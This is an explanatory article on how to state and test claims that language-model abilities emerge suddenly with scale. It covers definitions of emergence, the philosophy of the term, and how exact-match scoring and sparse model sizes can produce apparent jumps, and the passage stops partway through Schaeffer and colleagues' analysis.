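# Emergence in language models: how to test a claim that an ability appeared suddenly

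## Stating a claim of sudden ability so that it can be tested

In research on language models, emergence means that larger models have an ability that smaller models of the same kind lack. In an early example, three-digit addition, models up to a certain size got nearly every sum wrong, while larger ones began to get many right. Since 2022 researchers have argued over how many such jumps are real, how many come from the scoring method, and whether anyone could have predicted them. This is hard to settle in general but often possible for a single ability, provided someone has first written down exactly what increased from model to model, which questions the models were given and what counted as a right answer.

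### Training, loss and tests

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports that a token in that model averaged about 0.7 words. The network's output depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that start out random. During training, a program compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters to make that token more likely. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that programmers specify this procedure but not its result. For example, nobody enters the fact that apples grow on trees. Abilities such as arithmetic and translation are by-products of training, and people discover them by testing the finished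 model.

Pretraining loss, the standard measure of progress, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, averaged over the tokens of some unseen text. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half every time would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it one quarter would have a loss of 1.39. Loss falls in a regular way as developers add parameters, data and computing power, and formulas called scaling laws describe the fall. They hold over a wide range, more than seven orders of magnitude by one count from 2022.

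The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) credits Ganguli and colleagues (2022) with observing that overall loss declines smoothly while scores on individual tasks often jump. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes the same contrast and adds that, at a fixed model size, an ability can appear in one training run and not in another. The runs differ in their seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data.

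Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a procedure for scoring the answers, to measure what a model can do. BIG-bench is a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 such tasks. MMLU covers 57 subjects, including law, history and mathematics, with four options per question. The text that a model receives is the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question or an instruction, while a few-shot prompt puts some solved examples before it. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's parameters, so any improvement from the examples comes from their presence in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning.

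### The curves of 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the word "emergent" its present use in this field. They called an ability emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger models do, and they added that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend of the smaller models. On a graph of score against scale, scores for such an ability stay near the level of random guessing until scale reaches a threshold, then rise well above that level. Most of their graphs measured scale in FLOPs, the number of elementary arithmetic operations used in training.

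Their arithmetic test mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, and each prompt included two solved examples. Scores for GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 2 × 10²² FLOPs (13 billion parameters). Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose at 10²³ FLOPs (68 billion parameters).

MMLU showed a similar pattern at a larger scale. Guessing among four options yields 25%, and GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models did no better up to about 10²² FLOPs, or roughly 10 billion parameters. Models with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs and 70 to 280 billion parameters scored far above 25%. Wei and colleagues found this striking because it could mean that broad factual knowledge needs a model past that threshold.

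An ability that first appears in large models can later appear in smaller ones. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) lists models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that get between 98.5% and 100% of simple additions right. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), a model with 8 billion parameters scores 76.9% on MMLU before any training to follow instructions. Wei and colleagues had allowed for this, writing that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed. They listed 14 BIG-bench tasks on which Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. The threshold of 13 billion parameters in the arithmetic curve is likewise specific to one family of models and the way OpenAI trained it.

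The definition has stayed in use longer than the thresholds. Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, call it the most used definition in the academic literature. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives it, along with the best-known objection, Schaeffer and colleagues' 2023 argument that all-or-nothing scoring creates the jump.

Sudden abilities matter for safety testing because developers and regulators judge the next model partly by what they know of the current ones. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues note in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) that risk-based AI regulation assumes someone can work out a system's capabilities in advance. CSET gives the example of finding and exploiting critical software vulnerabilities. Defenders would have a harder time if models gained that ability abruptly at some scale than if it grew along a visible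 trend. Ganguli and colleagues made the general argument in 2022, according to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026).

### Zhao's programme

A graph that stays flat and then rises can fit several quite different explanations of how the models changed. Zhilin Zhao of Sun Yat-sen University therefore treats emergence as a hypothesis to break into parts, not as an explanation, in chapter 22 of *From Approximation to Emergence* (July 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning.

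Zhao's book is a synthesis. In the preface, Zhao describes its contribution as organising and comparing existing results, and claims no original discoveries. The curves come from Wei and colleagues, the doubts about scoring from Schaeffer and colleagues, and the solvable models and studies of internal circuits from a dozen other groups. The book's most distinctive mathematics splits the gap between a real model and an idealised infinite one into three errors, due to incomplete optimisation, limited architecture and limited data. Shu and colleagues had published essentially the same split in April 2026.

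Zhao mostly supplies an order of work. The investigator names the measured quantity, rules out artefacts, derives the jump in a model simple enough to solve, follows it through training, and then looks for the internal components that produce it and interferes with them. Parts of this are still a plan. Zhao proposes a theorem to aim for, in which smooth finite curves approach a sharp step at a calculable threshold, but leaves the proof to future work.

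The programme is organised around three possible sources of a jump, one of which is the scoring rule. If an underlying score grows steadily with the logarithm of scale, but the benchmark records only whether that score has passed a threshold, the recorded result will switch from failure to success even though nothing in the model changed abruptly.

A claim of sudden ability can also be stated in terms of finite-size behaviour, an idea from physics. A glass of water freezes sharply at one temperature because it holds an enormous number of molecules. In a cluster of a few dozen molecules, the same change spreads over a range of temperatures. By analogy, each finite model may have a smooth curve, while the curves grow steeper as the models get larger and approach a true step in the limit.

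The remaining source is a new mechanism, an internal computation that larger or longer-trained models contain and smaller or less-trained ones lack. Zhao's standard example is the induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. These sources can act together. A model may gradually acquire several parts and then combine them into a new circuit, while a pass-or-fail test detects only the last stage.

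### The ability observable

Before anyone can tell these cases apart, the height of the curve needs a definition. Zhao calls it the ability observable:

A_s(λ) = E[ m(M_s, x, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D_λ

The letter s is the quantity being increased, such as parameters, data or training steps, and M_s is the model at that value of s. The letter λ is the task condition, such as the number of digits in each number to be added. D_λ is the distribution of questions under that condition, and each draw gives a question x, including its prompt, and a correct answer y. The function m scores the model's response between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all draws from D_λ. A real test uses a limited sample of questions, so it estimates A_s(λ) with some sampling error.

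Published results for the largest GPT-3 model make the notation concrete. *a survey on GPT-3* (2022) gives these percentages of correct sums:

| Digits in each number (λ) | No solved examples | With solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.9 | 100.0 |
| 3 | 34.2 | 80.4 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 9.3 |

The model is the same throughout, so s is constant. Within each column, only λ changes, and three extra digits lower the score from 76.9% to under 1% without solved examples and from 100% to 9.3% with them. The prompt is part of x, so the two columns are separate observables. GPT-3 scores 34% on three-digit addition without solved examples and 80% with them, so whether it "can add three-digit numbers" depends on which prompt is meant.

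Wei and colleagues hold λ fixed in their graphs and vary s. Zhao's formal definition of an "emergence candidate" instead places the sharp change along λ. For each finite s, the curve over λ is smooth, but as s grows, the curves approach one with an abrupt change at a critical λ. The literature uses the same name for both, so anyone claiming a jump has to say whether it occurs along s or λ.

### What the claimant has to fix

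The choice of scale affects where a threshold falls. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and Gopher has 280 billion, but training them took almost the same compute, 5.6 × 10²³ and 5.5 × 10²³ FLOPs. Both score far above chance on MMLU. The two families' scores rise at the same place when plotted against compute, but at places a factor of four apart when plotted against parameters. Wei and colleagues concluded that no single axis captures scale and that emergence is best seen as a function of many correlated variables. They also plotted one set of curves against the models' loss on Wikipedia text, an axis that others later used to define emergence.

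The spacing between models matters as much as the axis. On the MMLU curve, compute rises 43-fold between the second-largest Gopher model, which has 7.1 billion parameters, and the largest. Over the same step, compute rises 66-fold for Chinchilla and 14-fold for GPT-3, which goes from 13 to 175 billion parameters. A line between two points this far apart looks like a sudden jump, however the score changed between them. If a score rose in exact proportion to the logarithm of compute across the eight GPT-3 models, the last step would still account for 36% of the total rise. "Sudden" should therefore be defined by a number, such as the maximum factor of scale within which the rise takes place, and the models tested should be spaced more closely than that.

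Whether an ability seems to appear suddenly can depend on which questions are used to test it. Wei and colleagues sorted all 210 BIG-bench tasks by the shape of their curves, and the arithmetic tasks ended up in different groups. They classed simple arithmetic as improving smoothly and modified arithmetic, the source of the famous curve, as emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA. No model beat chance on multistep arithmetic. The task named just "arithmetic" fitted none of their categories because its rise came at about one billion parameters. These results don't settle whether arithmetic as a general ability is emergent.

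Even "three-digit addition" does not fully specify a test. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and in about 30% of them nothing carries out of the units or the tens column. A test that happened to favour those pairs would be much easier than one that drew pairs uniformly at random. A proper statement can be short. For example, *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) names the model (Gemma-2-2b), defines each class of problems by the number of digits in the two operands, and puts two solved examples from the same class before every question.

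Results can depend on how many examples the prompt contains, where they come from, how they are laid out, and whether the model may write out intermediate steps. On word problems, prompts that elicited step-by-step reasoning from LaMDA beat ordinary prompts only from about 10²³ FLOPs upwards, so the two kinds of prompt give different curves for the same problems. A small advantage from one prompt can also be noise. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 was at chance with one example and reached about 55% with several on the development questions. Wei and colleagues report that this advantage disappeared on the official test set.

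The scoring rule determines how much credit a near miss gets. If the right answer is 802 and the model produces 812, exact match gives 0, while a rule that credits each correct digit gives two thirds. A third rule ignores what the model wrote and records the probability it assigned to 802. The scoring rule also includes details such as whether "The answer is 802." counts as a match.

Finally, the claim should state the score at which an ability counts as present. Guessing gets 25% on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and practically zero on sums. Wei and colleagues asked for performance "substantially above random", which can be a low bar. They list four- and five-digit addition and subtraction as emerging in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which got 25.5% of the four-digit additions and 9.3% of the five-digit additions right in the table above. A model can meet this standard and still be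 wrong too often to be useful for arithmetic.

A short test also makes it hard to tell whether a model is at the floor. The BIG-bench task on logical arguments, one of those that Wei and colleagues counted as emergent, has 32 questions. At a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is almost 9 percentage points, so it is easy to confuse a model that is guessing with one that has begun to learn.

### Three working definitions

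Researchers have used at least three working definitions of a sudden ability, and they disagree about how much one can conclude from a performance curve alone.

Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that is absent from small models and present in large ones. This is too broad, because it also covers abilities that grow gradually. CSET notes that the one-sentence definition includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability, though Wei and colleagues plainly intend both. To apply the definition to the BIG-bench tasks, two of the co-authors judged the curves by eye and labelled a task emergent only when they confidently agreed. They listed 67 emergent tasks, of which 25 first rose above chance with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only with PaLM. They conceded that "near-random" is subjective and said that any fixed cut-off would be just as subjective, which is true, but a fixed cut-off would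 let other people apply the same test.

The creators of BIG-bench replaced the eye with a formula, which Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, restate. Arrange the models by scale and list their scores. Let I be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest comes first. Take the steps from each score to the next and square them. Then

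breakthroughness = I ÷ √(median of the squared steps)

linearity = I ÷ √(mean of the squared steps)

One large step barely changes the median but greatly raises the mean, so a curve with a single large jump has high breakthroughness and low linearity. Suppose six models score 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 80%. The steps between them are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 75 points. The square root of the median squared step is 1, so breakthroughness is 80/1, or 80. The square root of the mean squared step is about 33.6, so linearity is 80/33.6, or about 2.4. If the scores rise evenly instead, from 0 to 16, 32, 48, 64 and 80%, both measures equal 5.

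The formula is useful for ranking hundreds of tasks, but it has weaknesses when applied to a single task. If the small steps are 2 points instead of 1, so that the scores are 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 80%, breakthroughness drops from 80 to 40, although the jump to 80% is hardly less sudden. If the scores start out perfectly flat, the median is zero and the ratio is undefined. The formula also does not account for the distances between models, so uneven spacing inflates the result. A score exactly proportional to the logarithm of compute would get 9.5 on the eight GPT-3 models and 7 on eight evenly spaced ones.

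The result also depends on the random seed. Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to count, with 250 seeds at each size. With the same data and settings, one seed's curve jumped sharply while another's rose almost in a straight line. High breakthroughness is thus a property of a particular set of training runs and may not reflect anything about the ability itself.

Lubana and colleagues think that a jump on one task should never have been enough. In their definition a capability is emergent along some axis of scale if three things hold:

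- performance on a task that needs the capability improves nonlinearly;
- several tasks show such an improvement at the same time;
- the model acquires a structure underlying the data, this structure is instrumental to the capability, and progress on the one correlates directly with progress on the other.

The reasoning comes from physics, where a phase change alters many properties of a material at once because its internal arrangement has changed. If several abilities improve suddenly at the same time, they probably depend on a structure that the model has just acquired. This might be the grammar of a language, which helps with every task that needs coherent sentences, or a pair of attention heads that make in-context learning possible. Lubana and colleagues deliberately leave the word "structure" informal and present their overall definition as one of many possible ones.

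This standard is more demanding, but in places vaguer. "Nonlinear" is ambiguous unless the claim names the axis, because a score that forms a straight line against the logarithm of compute forms a curve against compute itself. "At the same time" is easy to meet when neighbouring models are far apart in scale. Wei and colleagues saw performance on transliteration, word unscrambling and Persian question-answering start to rise sharply at around the same scale as arithmetic, but with 14-fold gaps in compute between models, abilities that emerged at quite different scales could appear at the same point on the graph. A correlation between structure and performance is also weaker evidence than a demonstration that removing the structure removes the ability.

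The definition of Wei and colleagues, with numbers filled in, is the most practical of the three for first stating a claim. Breakthroughness is useful for choosing which tasks to study more closely. The third condition of Lubana and colleagues describes what an investigator would hope to have by the end of the investigation, and requiring it at the start would rule out nearly every claim before anyone could examine it.

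### A loose claim rewritten

"Large models can add three-digit numbers" makes one explicit claim, that some models have the ability, and two implicit ones, that smaller models lack it and that the transition is quick. A testable version might read as follows.

> The models share one architecture and one mixture of training data. They come in eight sizes, each with twice the training compute of the one before, and three seeds per size. The test has 2,000 pairs of whole numbers drawn uniformly from 100 to 999. Each prompt contains two solved sums drawn in the same way, then the question, and the model may not write intermediate steps. An answer is correct if the first number in the model's most probable continuation exactly matches the right sum. For some amount of training compute C, average accuracy is under 5% at every size trained with C or less and over 80% at every size trained with 4C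 or more, with at least two sizes in each group.

With 2,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points at 5% accuracy and about 0.9 points at 80%, small enough for the two levels to be meaningful. The levels are conventions, and others would work as well if the claimant picks them before seeing the curve.

Some results would refute the rewritten claim but not the loose one. Suppose that accuracy over the eight sizes is 1, 3, 11, 26, 48, 71, 88 and 95%. Large models can add and small ones cannot, so the loose claim holds. But accuracy takes five doublings of compute, a 32-fold increase, to climb from under 5% to over 80%, so the claim of a jump within a factor of four is false. If accuracy were 1, 1, 2, 3, 40, 91, 97 and 98%, the rewritten claim would hold for this family, prompt and scoring rule, and the next step would be to look for the source of the jump.

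We cannot tell from the GPT-3 series whether an ability appeared suddenly or gradually between its two largest models. They differ 14-fold in training compute, or nearly four doublings, with no model in between, so the results are consistent with either a sudden jump or a steady rise.

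## Why the word emergence does not explain the jump

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites figures from an earlier survey in which a model with 6 billion parameters gets 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion gets 8%, and one with 175 billion gets 80%. If someone trained models of the sizes in between and the jump remained, we would still need to explain why the largest model can add. A common answer is that addition emerged at scale, but this adds almost nothing to the figures because it doesn't identify a cause.

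### What the answer leaves out

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it, a larger model has it, and nobody could have foreseen the change from the trend. Saying that the largest model can add because the ability emerged therefore doesn't explain why it can add. The first two parts of the definition repeat what the curve shows, and the third describes what forecasters could have predicted, not how the model works.

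The same answer would have fitted other results. Addition would still have "emerged" if the rise had come at 1 billion parameters or at a trillion, if subtraction had come long before addition, or if the score had levelled off at 30%. If no model had ever learned to add, one could have said that the models were still too small. A real explanation would have ruled out some of these outcomes in advance.

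Saying that an ability emerged also does not identify what to change to produce it. A developer who wants a 13-billion-parameter model to add numbers could train it for longer, put more worked sums into its data or change how it splits numbers into tokens, and "it emerged" gives no reason to prefer one of these. "Scale" is not much better, because the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 has more and wider layers than the 13-billion-parameter version and used more training compute, and any of these might have made the difference.

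Wei and colleagues wrote that emergence "motivates future research on why such abilities are acquired", so they were not offering the word as an explanation. The objection applies to people who do treat it as one, and some still do. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) contains the complaint that "emergence" merely names the phenomenon.

### Emergence relative to a theory

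The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim made a more general version of this argument in 1948. Some of their contemporaries held that certain properties of wholes, such as the liquidity of water, could never be predicted from the parts. Hempel and Oppenheim replied that such a claim has no definite meaning until someone specifies what counts as a part, and which attributes of the parts and which theory one may use to make the prediction. A property is then emergent relative to those choices if one cannot deduce it from those attributes using that theory.

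Whether a property counts as emergent can depend on which parts one considers, what one knows about how they are related, and which theory one has. One can find the volume of a brick wall by adding up the volumes of its bricks, but not those of its molecules. Predicting the voltage of several connected batteries requires knowing how they are wired together as well as the voltage of each one. Predicting the current between copper and zinc in acid requires a theory of batteries. On Hempel and Oppenheim's view, emergence reflects what people know at a given time, and a property can stop being emergent when a new theory makes it predictable. They also denied that a new kind of thing must be seen before anyone can predict it. Mendeleev, for example, described the element germanium in 1871, before chemists discovered it in 1886.

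On this reading, Wei and colleagues' definition refers to one rather weak theory, that scores will continue the trend of the smaller models. The rise in addition scores is emergent relative to that theory. The same rise in the same models might be predictable from a law that connected the score to pretraining loss. Anyone who calls an ability unpredictable should therefore say which prediction method failed.

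*The Futility of Emergence* (2007), by the rationality and AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the best-known popular criticism of the word. Yudkowsky accepts the phrase "emerges from" when it introduces a specific model of how something works. For example, gravity arises from the curvature of spacetime, and general relativity describes how. He objects to calling something "emergent" without such a model. Someone told that intelligence is "an emergent phenomenon" can make no new predictions and learns nothing about its internal parts. Yudkowsky suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence, or replacing it with "magic", and checking whether the sentence conveys any less.

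*Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that "consciousness is an emergent phenomenon" conveys more than "consciousness is a phenomenon", because it means that consciousness arises from simpler things that lack it. This seems right. Similarly, calling addition in GPT-3 emergent conveys that nobody wrote an addition routine into the model. But nobody wrote in the abilities that improved smoothly either, so this cannot explain why addition jumped.

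### Uses that carry content

Wei and colleagues traced their use of the word *emergence* to *More Is Different*, an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson (1972). Anderson accepted that the same fundamental laws govern all ordinary matter, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct everything else. Large collections of particles have properties that one would not find by extrapolating from a few.

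Anderson's argument begins with ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with a nitrogen atom at the top, which turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second by quantum tunnelling. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and inverts at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has seen it invert at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule with about 40 atoms should not be expected to invert at all, and sugars made by living things all keep the same handedness. The same laws govern all these molecules, yet the larger ones have a lasting asymmetry that ammonia lacks. Anderson adds that matter can go through mathematically sharp phase transitions in the limit of infinitely many particles. Deriving such behaviour from the laws can be very hard. Physicists took 30 years to explain superconductivity after they had all the laws they needed.

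"More is different" only describes the pattern in these molecules. The explanation comes from the theory of tunnelling, which includes a quantity that changes from one molecule to the next. The pattern also need not be abrupt. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review covering physics, biology and the social sciences, defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. For example, a piece of gold is shiny but a gold atom is not. Discontinuity and unpredictability often accompany novelty, but nobody has established that either is necessary or sufficient for it.

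In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) made the idea more exact. He calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the outside conditions and the rule that governs the parts, but only by simulation, that is, by applying the rule step by step. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are live, and a live cell survives if two or three are. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether the R pentomino, a pattern of five live cells, would grow forever was to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps.

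Bedau intends weak emergence as a fact about the system, whereas emergence in Hempel and Oppenheim's sense depends on current theory. Even someone with unlimited computing power would have to go through the steps. The claim has content because a shortcut would make it false. For language models, it would mean that the only way to find where a jump falls is to train the models, since training repeatedly applies an update rule. If someone derived the threshold from a formula, the jump would not be weakly emergent, at least where the formula holds.

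Researchers can also find laws for weakly emergent behavior. You usually have to run a particular random pattern in the Game of Life to tell whether it will soon produce a glider, a small shape that travels across the grid. But the proportion of random patterns that do so is stable and measurable. Similarly, it might be impossible to predict which seeds will produce a model that can add, but still possible to predict what share of them will.

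Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* adds a condition to Bedau's because a long simulation can produce disorder as easily as a pattern. The large-scale states must also be compressible, which roughly means that a description much shorter than a full list can capture them.

### The test of a simpler description

Krakauer and colleagues build their test on a similar idea. They say emergence requires a coarse-grained description, which has far fewer variables than the detailed account but still predicts what the system will do, making the details unnecessary. In fluid dynamics, for example, an engineer can work with the pressure and total mass of the water in a pipe and ignore the position and momentum of each molecule. The change that makes such a description possible need not be abrupt.

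They say that the term typically applies when at least some of these conditions hold:

- **Scaling:** adding more components produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
- **Criticality:** a rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces an organisation that calls for a new description.
- **Compression:** the system uses compressed internal representations to become more accurate or efficient.
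- **Novel bases:** the system finds a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
- **Generalisation:** capabilities that arose from one task help to solve different ones.

A claim of emergence needs more evidence when the system has been trained. In a crystal, structure comes from simple interactions among nearly identical parts, which Krakauer and colleagues call "knowledge-out" emergence. Language models fall under "knowledge-in" emergence, along with brains and economies, because their training adjusts every parameter to fit an enormous body of human text. Their impressive behaviour may therefore reflect little more than that text. A performance curve cannot show whether it does, so the investigator has to look inside the network.

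Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the evidence is incomplete for all three kinds of emergence claim in the literature on language models. The first two are that abilities improve sharply with scale and that models gain abilities nobody trained them for. For these claims, nobody had conclusively shown that the abilities were new and general, that they did not depend on memorised data, that simpler models lacked them, or that they were surprising given the training text. The third is that language models form internal models of the world. The leading example is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, in which researchers found a representation of the board. A later analysis described that representation as a large bag of heuristics, and Krakauer and colleagues saw only weak evidence that the network relied on it to predict moves.

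Krakauer and colleagues were more persuaded by work on a convolutional network, a type often used for images. Guth and Ménard found that the statistics of the network's learned features changed form at the point where the test loss peaked before falling again. Krakauer and colleagues call this an emergent capability. They distinguish it from emergent intelligence, the use of a few adaptable ideas to solve a wide range of problems, which in 2025 they considered unproven in language models.

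The test usefully directs attention to the inside of the network. But it does not specify how much simpler the new description must be or how well it must predict, so two people could apply it to the same network and disagree. A jump that has been explained can also fail the test. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that works only when its last piece is in place. Performance leaps when that piece is added, but they would not call the leap emergent. If GPT-3 learned addition this way, an investigator could explain the jump completely and find no emergence in their sense.

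### Havlík's contrary case

The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that these abilities are truly emergent, and that disputes over scoring rules, loss thresholds and in-context learning miss the reason. Each artificial neuron does simple, well-understood arithmetic, but the ability to recognise a cat belongs to the network as a whole. Such abilities can't be calculated from a description of the neurons, because the network is nonlinear and extremely sensitive to small changes. Havlík cites Summers and Dinneen (2021), who found that changing a single starting weight by about one ten-billionth can have the same effect as redrawing all the weights. Adapting an idea from Bedau, he concludes that the way to discover a network's abilities is to train it.

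Havlík also imagines a world in which people had only ever built large models. Nobody there would have seen an ability jump, because there would be no small models for comparison, but the abilities would have arisen from the neurons in the same way. This is a good argument against defining emergence by the shape of a curve, but it also means that emergence in Havlík's sense cannot explain that shape. Havlík accepts that the term applies to abilities that improve smoothly as much as to those that appear suddenly, so it gives no reason why three-digit addition should behave differently from a task that improved steadily. CSET likewise treats the sense used in the study of complex systems as related to, but distinct from, the one used for language models. The objection to "it emerged" does not refute Havlík's classification, and applies only if someone offers that classification as the cause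 of a jump.

Some of Havlík's other conclusions are more doubtful. He holds that a mechanistic explanation is not a satisfactory goal, because nobody could deduce a network's ability to generalise from the activity of each neuron. He also holds that looking for one special kind of cause misunderstands emergence. But an explanation can start from a few larger components and how they connect, much as the wiring diagram accounts for the voltage of a set of batteries. Such an explanation is still possible if a tiny change at the start may lead to a different network. Havlík describes how pretraining loss falls along a regular curve as models grow, so some large-scale quantities are predictable even when the individual weights are not. Experiments would have to show whether the onset of addition is one of them.

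### What an explanation would have to supply

To explain a jump, someone would have to name a critical variable, a measurable quantity whose value determines whether the ability is present. They would have to predict the threshold, the value of that variable at which the ability appears, before testing the models in question. They would also have to describe an intervention that should move the jump and predict the direction.

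Suppose the hypothesis is that a model of a given size learns three-digit addition once it has seen 200,000 sums that involve carrying. If one training passage in 10,000 contains such a sum, the ability should appear after about 2 billion passages. If the developer doubles the share of those passages, the ability should appear after about 1 billion. If accuracy rises at 2 billion in both cases, the hypothesis is wrong, even if it fitted the first curve well. Changing the share directly is necessary because parameters, compute and loss usually change together from one model to the next, so a threshold in one can look like a threshold in another.

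Bedau describes a simulation of evolution that comes close to meeting all these demands. Simulated agents search for food, and the genes that control their behaviour mutate when they reproduce. Across runs with different fixed mutation rates, the gene pool went from nearly frozen to nearly random as the rate rose from about 0.001 to 0.01, and the agents did best at rates just below this transition. The proposed explanation was that rates near the transition balance keeping useful strategies against trying new ones.

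If so, a mutation rate that could itself evolve should move into the band, and it did. In control runs, where natural selection did not act on the rate, it drifted randomly. The experimenters then scrambled every agent's behavioural genes at step 333,333, leaving the population with nothing useful to preserve. The average mutation rate rose sharply, then returned to its earlier level as the agents recovered. Bedau classes this behaviour as weakly emergent, but the hypothesis about balance let the experimenters work out which way the rate would move.

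## Checking whether the scoring rule made the jump

Of the possible causes of a jump, the scoring rule is the easiest to test, because an investigator can rescore the models' existing answers without any new training. If the rule made the jump, some steadily rising quantity should determine the score, and the investigator should be able to calculate from that quantity and the rule where the jump appears. Scoring the same answers with a different rule should also turn the jump into a gradual rise.

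### A threshold on a steady score

A pass-or-fail test can hide a continuous quantity, which Zhao calls the latent score. Let Z_s be the latent score of a model of scale s on a randomly drawn question, and suppose that an answer passes when Z_s exceeds a threshold τ. The benchmark then reports

A_s = P(Z_s > τ)

where P is the probability over questions. Suppose the average latent score rises by 1 with every tenfold increase in compute, and scores on individual questions form a bell curve around the average with a standard deviation of 0.2. The pass rate is 2% when the average is 0.4 below the threshold and 98% when it is 0.4 above, so the climb takes a 6.3-fold increase in compute. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the same climb takes only a 1.6-fold increase. The average rises at the same rate in both cases. The second curve is steeper because the questions are more alike in difficulty.

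In his 2023 blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory), the computer scientist Boaz Barak gives the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. Jump height increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to almost 100% within a short period.

Multiple-choice tests are similar. They usually give a point if the model puts more probability on the right option than on any other. On a question with two options, raising the right option's probability from 0.30 to 0.49 earns nothing, but raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 earns the full point. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that gradual progress produces gradual results when the scoring rule is continuous.

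### Exact match over several tokens

If a model gets each of L tokens right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it passes an exact-match test with probability p^L. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Exact match (p¹⁰) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
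| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

For a ten-token answer, raising the per-token accuracy p from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 11 percentage points to exact match. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95, an increase half as large, adds 49 points. The slope of p^L is never more than L, the number of tokens, so a 50-point jump in exact match on this answer requires p to rise by at least 5 points.

The same arithmetic can be applied to the three-digit addition scores of 1%, 8% and 80% for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If every answer had three digits and errors were independent, accuracy per digit would be the cube root of each score, or 22%, 43% and 93%. Per tenfold increase in parameters, exact match rises by 21 points between the first two models and 64 between the last two, while accuracy per digit rises by 64 and then 44. Because the per-digit figures are inferred from exact match, they show only that steady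 progress would have been enough to produce the jump. Finding out whether it did requires examining the models' wrong answers.

### Success rates too small to see

A short test makes the flat part of the curve look flatter than it is. A model with a true success rate of 0.001 has about a 90% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test. Three models with true rates of 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.002 have about a 70% chance of all scoring zero on that test, although the third model's success rate is four times the first's.

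In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured very low success rates by sampling answers to each question until one or two passed, then dividing the number of passes by the number of samples. They stopped at about 100,000 samples per question, so they could measure rates near 1 in 100,000. They trained models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and used all but the largest to predict how the largest would do. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they predicted a success rate of 5.987% and measured 5.990%. On Emoji Movie, a BIG-bench task that researchers often cite as emergent, they predicted 0.31% and measured 0.26%.

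All these rates are below 6%. The experiment therefore shows that what looks like a flat line at zero can have a measurable trend, but not that the trend continues through the steep part of the curve.

### The tests by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, combined these effects, blaming many reported jumps mainly on the scoring rule, with help from small tests and from having too few large models. They began with a scaling law in which the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N:

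loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with α negative

The chance of producing the right token is e^(−loss), so the chance of getting all L tokens right, as exact match requires, is roughly e^(−L × loss). Loss changes smoothly with model size N, but exact match can stay near zero over a wide range of sizes before it visibly rises. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that errors on different tokens are not independent, and used the approximation only for the general shape of the curve.

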